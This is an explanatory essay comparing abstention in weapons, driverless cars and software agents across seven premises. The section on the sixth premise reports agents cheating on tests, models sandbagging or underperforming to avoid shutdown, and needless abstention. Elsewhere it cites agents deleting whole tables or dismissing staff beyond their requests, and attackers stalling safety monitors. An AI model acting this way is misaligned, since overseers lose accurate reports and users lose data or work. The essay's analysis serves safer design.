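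A ship's last defence against an incoming missile has only seconds to work. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, can detect, evaluate, track and fire at targets by itself, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used one against a missile that had come within a nautical mile, Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reported. A missile flying at 600 miles an hour covers that distance in about seven seconds.

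The last case is a coding agent migrating a database, which means moving its data from an old structure to a new one. Suppose an online shop keeps each customer's whole address in one field and wants the street, city and postcode in separate fields. The agent has converted 50,000 of the 100,000 customer records when it finds addresses in a format it doesn't recognize.

| Premise | Weapon searching for a radar | Ship's last defence | Agent halfway through a migration |
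|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One identifiable act can be blocked | Yes, the final dive | Yes, firing the gun | Only if a single step makes the new data live |
| 2. Doing nothing is safe | Usually | No, the missile may hit | Only if the old data are intact |
| 3. The conditions of competence can be listed and tested | Largely | Partly, since friendly aircraft can look like missiles | Not in general, but the agent can rehearse on a copy |
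| 4. Someone can be asked in time | Only with an operator and a working radio link | No | Usually |
| 5. The doubt concerns facts, not goals | Yes, once a commander has chosen the targets | Yes | Often not |
| 6. The system gains nothing by acting or abstaining wrongly | Yes | Yes | No, if its training rewarded finishing |
| 7. No opponent can profit by triggering abstention | No, the enemy can switch the radar off | No, an attacker wants the gun to hold fire | Only if outsiders can't influence what it reads |

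The ship's gun fails three of the seven tests, so an agent could closely resemble a weapon and still be poorly suited to abstention.

Driverless cars fall somewhere between weapons and software agents. They can do irreversible physical harm within seconds, as weapons can, but they also operate among the public all day and encounter situations nobody planned for.

### 1. One identifiable act can be blocked

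Firing a gun is a physical event, and engineers can put a switch in the firing circuit. A weapon that dives at its target is almost as easy to stop if it has a radio link. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes the maker as saying that operators of the Mini Harpy, a related weapon, can stop an attack at any stage. The weapon can then attack again.

A general agent has many more ways to do harm than a weapon. In Liu and colleagues' simulated test workplaces, 176 of the 541 tools could change something. Different actions can also have the same effect. An agent can lose a customer's address by deleting the record, by overwriting it with blanks, or by changing a setting so that a nightly program deletes it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites evidence that individually safe steps can do harm in sequence because no step checks whether the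 previous one worked.

Designers can address this by adding a single step that can be blocked. The agent builds the new customer table beside the old one, and the shop keeps using the old table until one command swaps them. A person or a simple program can then block that command. The same approach works for payments if all the money has to go through one system. It works badly for an agent that negotiates by email, because any message might commit the company to something.

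### 2. Doing nothing is safe

Events continue when an agent does nothing, so the same inaction can lead to opposite outcomes. *OMIT the Action* (2026), a test of how language models judge decisions not to act, uses the example of a suffering deer. If a friend will put the deer down only when asked, saying nothing leaves it suffering. If the friend will do it unless somebody objects, saying nothing means the deer dies.

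Doing nothing is usually tolerable for the radar weapon, which keeps circling. But it has to come down somewhere eventually, and in the meantime the target radar may help shoot down the attacker's aircraft.

On a ship, doing nothing can be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, and an operator had silenced the incoming-missile alarm because, he said later, it went off too easily. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain said the crew normally kept the gun out of automatic mode because it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. Automatic mode might not have saved the ship, because the missiles may have come through the gun's blind zone, but the crew had accepted less protection to avoid false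 alarms and mistaken shots.

The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made the opposite mistake in December 2024. They took US Navy jets for enemy missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed another, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The two people in the downed jet ejected and survived. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, and the crew wrongly believed it was working.

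Chow's rule gives abstaining a fixed cost, but here the cost depends on what the approaching object is. Let *p* be the probability that it is a missile, *M* the number of people who die if the crew holds fire on a missile, and *F* the number who die if the crew fires on a harmless aircraft. If the gun always hits, holding fire costs *p* × *M* lives on average and firing costs (1 − *p*) × *F*, so firing costs fewer lives when

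*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

With 37 sailors at risk and two people in a jet, the crew should fire if the probability of a missile is above about 5%. If the object might instead be an airliner with 200 people on board, the threshold rises to 84%, so no single default is right for both situations.

An agent that stops halfway through a migration can also cause damage. The shop's software may no longer find half of the addresses, and undoing the work isn't always simple. According to the documentation of Django, a toolkit for building websites, the widely used database system MySQL can't return to an earlier point when a change to a database's structure fails partway, so somebody has to reverse the changes by hand. Undoing only part of the work can leave records that contradict each other. *Planarian* (2026) gives the example of restoring an old report on the agent's own machine after the agent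 has updated a remote database. Restoring last night's backup would also erase any orders placed since the migration began.

The best remedy is to prepare safe stopping points before the work begins. While the old table is still in use, the agent can stop at record 50,000 without affecting any customers. *Planarian* describes software that saves the state of an agent's work so that the agent can return to it or try an alternative in a separate branch. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) examines the open problem of how much of a long task to undo, and when an agent should repair its partial work instead. Another open problem is how to undo one agent's work in a shared database while leaving other agents' work in place.

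### 3. The conditions of competence can be listed and tested

Radars transmit recognizable signals, so engineers can list the signals a weapon should attack and test the weapon against them. Such lists can still go out of date. The Stark's warning equipment had the Exocet missile's signal in its library, but the entry may have been flawed or old, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had a different problem on freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it paused freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars had trouble with construction zones, told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and later resumed the rides. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near San Francisco. The next day another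 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred them. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states too. It said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

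A list of difficult conditions helps only if the system can tell when one of them applies. Any such list would include construction zones, and Waymo had known about this one for months, but its cars apparently failed to recognize the closure or to respond to it correctly.

This is harder still for a general agent, because people can ask it to do almost anything, on systems its developers have never seen. Ten yes-or-no facts about a database, such as whether it has a recent backup, allow 1,024 combinations. Checking the conditions before the agent starts isn't enough, because in 97 of Liu and colleagues' 263 pairs of tasks, the reason to hold back came to light only after the agent had begun to use its tools.

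Agents have one advantage over weapons and cars. A company can copy its database and have the agent migrate the copy first, but nobody can rehearse a real war or a citywide blackout. If the rehearsal fails at record 50,001, customers aren't affected, and the company can fix the strange addresses before the real migration. A rehearsal on the company's own data is better evidence than a general test score, but it won't show how the migration affects customers who are using the shop at the same time, or how outside services will react.

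### 4. Someone can be asked in time

The buyer's choice partly determines whether anyone can stop a radar-hunting weapon. IAI offers one such weapon with either operator control or fully autonomous operation. A ship's crew has no such choice when a missile is seven seconds away. Even with more time, people may not react. During the Gettysburg incident, a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

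Agents usually have more time than they use. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that the software company PocketOS lost three months of customer data in the nine-second database deletion mentioned at the beginning. The agent could presumably have waited an hour for an answer. A migration can normally wait too, unless the shop is already offline. This premise therefore holds better for many agents than for some weapons, if somebody is available to answer.

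That becomes less likely when many systems ask at once. On 20 December 2025 a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo gave its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

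Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a company has 800 cars and ten remote operators, and each request takes an operator one minute. The operators can answer ten requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks once every 400 minutes, so two requests arrive each minute and the operators are idle 80% of the time. In a blackout each moving car asks once every 40 minutes, so 20 requests arrive each minute. The backlog grows until half the fleet is standing still and the 400 cars still moving send only ten requests a minute, which the operators can handle. A car that asks at that point waits 40 minutes for a reply.

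The stopped cars can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that this happened with some robotaxis, so staff might have had to free certain cars before the rest could move. That is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

The same could happen to software agents. If a cloud provider changed how its service responded, thousands of agents running the same model might stop with the same question within minutes. This would violate both the assumption in the theorems about mentors that a reply comes at every step and the assumption in ordinary staffing plans that requests arrive more or less independently.

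When one fact would resolve every agent's doubt, though, it makes sense to give it to all of them. After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". An operator could likewise answer the same question from a thousand agents at once, but a mistake in that answer would be repeated a thousand times.

### 5. The doubt concerns facts, not goals

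Once a commander has decided to attack the radars in an area, the main uncertainty left for the weapon to resolve is whether a signal comes from one of them. Similarly, a ship's crew knows it wants to stop missiles and has to work out whether it is looking at one. Better sensors can help answer both questions.

Some of an agent's doubts are also about facts. The agent in Antipov's report mistook a live database for a test one during a migration, and it could have checked which one it was connected to. But Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also cite a case where someone asked an agent to "get rid of" a particular record and the agent deleted the entire table. In another, an agent dismissed an employee after someone asked only for advice about managing poor performance. More information about the table or the employee's work wouldn't have shown what these people wanted. A general agent can judge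 its own competence accurately and still misunderstand what someone wants it to do.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that an organization decide in advance which actions need explicit approval and attach that rule to the agent's tools. If a request involved dismissing someone, software would check the records for an approval, so the agent wouldn't have to judge from the request's wording whether dismissal was a serious step. Part of the uncertainty about what people want then becomes a factual question that a simple program can answer.

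This works well for actions an organization can name beforehand, such as dismissals, payments and deletions. It doesn't help much with how the agent does a permitted task. The shop's owner might approve the new address fields without realizing that the agent plans to drop the old delivery notes, which were in the same field.

### 6. The system gains nothing by acting or abstaining wrongly

The Phalanx and the Harpy get no reward for finishing a task, so they have no incentive to misreport what they detect. An AI agent may have learned from rewards, which can favour unjustified action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the pressure to proceed "compliance bias". They cite work showing that tests of web agents gave zero both to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card. The agents that cheated on impossible programming tasks had a similar incentive. Tests can also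 reward doing nothing. On one well-known benchmark, an agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, more than GPT-4o.

A model can also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call **sandbagging**. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that leading models can selectively underperform when told to, and that some have done so uninstructed as part of broader scheming. According to *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models may also underperform when a prompt leads them to believe that high scores will have bad consequences, such as being shut down. The effect was weaker in programming, where models wrote in their reasoning that they would do badly and then produced correct code.

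Sandbagging would undermine abstention because evaluators use test results to decide where a system is competent. If a model hid an ability, evaluators would set its domain of competence too narrowly, and they couldn't take "I can't do this" as evidence that it couldn't. They might also leave out safeguards against an ability they believed it lacked.

Psychologists have a test for people who fake poor memory, and evaluators can try it on models. Someone guessing on 100 two-choice questions should get about 50 right, and has less than a 0.2% chance of getting 35 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* applied this idea to small models that had been told to do badly. But the models tended to favour answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the right ones, so a test that looks only for scores below chance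 would miss this.

However, an agent can abstain needlessly without a motive. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models often chose "Unknown" on two-choice questions when the prompt offered it. Without that option, they got about 66% of the same questions right. They would score about that by knowing a third of the answers and guessing the rest, so some of the abstentions were reasonable. But when the models were asked why they had abstained, their explanations attributed it to the question at least 94.6% of the time. An agent's explanation of why it stopped is therefore weak evidence of the real reason.

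The people who run a system may also benefit when it abstains. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to discriminate against certain applicants. It trains its model to report artificially low confidence about them, then presents its failure to approve their loans as caution. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) proposes a way for outside auditors to detect this. If the model reports 60% confidence for a group of applicants but is right about 95% of them, the auditor has grounds to suspect that the low confidence is artificial.

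Developers can reduce these incentives by scoring needless abstention as well as unjustified action, as Liu and colleagues' paired tasks do. Evaluators can also judge competence from results under varied conditions rather than from the model's reports about itself. Neither measure would reliably detect a capable model that consistently underperformed.

### 7. No opponent can profit by triggering abstention

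This premise is false for both weapons. A radar crew can make a radar-hunting weapon hold back by switching the radar off. But a radar that is off can't track aircraft, so the crew loses much of what it was trying to protect and the attacker still gains something.

According to IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), that weapon also has a camera and can attack targets that aren't transmitting. The enemy can no longer rely on switching off its radar to avoid attack, but the weapon also loses a clear reason to hold back. It now has to recognize a silent radar by its appearance, which is harder than detecting a transmission. Other users will probably also want to reduce a system's caution if their opponents exploit it.

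If a ship's crew held fire whenever an object might be friendly, an attacker could make a missile imitate the flight path of a friendly aircraft, and the crew might die.

A cautious driverless car has to stop for anyone who steps in front of it, so one person can hold up a street. *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that outsiders can sometimes stall the program that checks a software agent's actions, and that some of these programs then let the actions through. An agent migrating a company's own database is less exposed to such attacks than one that reads web pages, but even a customer record can contain text that somebody wrote to confuse the agent.

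If abstaining is safe, the best defence is to block the action whenever the check doesn't finish. An attacker can then delay the work but can't use the delay to get a harmful action approved. The shop that keeps using its old table loses a day but no data. When the delay itself causes harm, as on the ship, designers have to make abstention harder to trigger.

### What carries over from weapons

None of the seven premises holds in all three cases, so the analogy can't establish that abstention will make general agents safe. Five practices can still carry over from weapons, although each has drawbacks.

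People can decide in advance how much doubt is too much. A commander sets a weapon's limits before launch, and a company can set an agent's limits before a migration, when nobody is under pressure to finish. Because people can't foresee every situation, they can set a rule based on the harm at stake instead of a fixed threshold. The right threshold for a ship's gun, for example, moved from 5% to 84% when the case changed from a jet to an airliner. People may also relax a limit once it becomes a nuisance, as the Stark's operator did with his alarm. Waymo loosened its confirmation rules too, but it studied the outage first and gave a reason, which is a much better way to do it.

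The burden of proof can fall on whoever wants to act. California's freeway restrictions remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems, so the state doesn't have to prove that the next trip would be dangerous. Waymo could object by citing its safety record, which it claims includes 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance. If that were equally true on freeways, moving passengers into ordinary cars could cause more injuries. But an average over all roads isn't much evidence about the danger to workers in a closed lane. Waymo can also gather better evidence in the meantime, because it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. For a ship under attack, the burden should instead fall on whoever wants to hold back.

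The block can sit outside the learned model, in ordinary software that the model can't override with arguments. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this in 144 scenarios with seven families of models. The block stopped 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and let the agent proceed in 75–92% of the scenarios where it had authorization. These results are useful but far from a guarantee. If the block stops 90% of hazardous actions and its misses are independent, an agent that attempts ten will get at least one through about 65% of the time. The software can also check only for conditions that somebody has specified.

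Developers can test abstention like any other function. Liu and colleagues found that an agent's skill at holding back was largely independent of its skill at completing tasks, so ordinary performance tests can't replace tests of abstention. Before lifting the restrictions, California wants proof that Waymo's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The obvious objection is that testers will prepare for the kind of failure that has just happened. After the blackout, the engineer Philip Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake might knock out traffic signals, block roads and cut the link to the operators at once, and a car that had passed a separate test for each of these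 could still fail.

Finally, systems can report every abstention. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want each pause to leave a record of what was missing, what the agent did about it and how things turned out. A developer could then see that 300 agents had stopped over the same address format and fix the problem once. But if 1,000 agents each pause 20 times a day, they produce 20,000 reports, which people will soon ignore. Grouping reports by cause would help. Managers may also treat pauses as failures and press for fewer, and developers can most easily comply by letting the agents act on weaker evidence.
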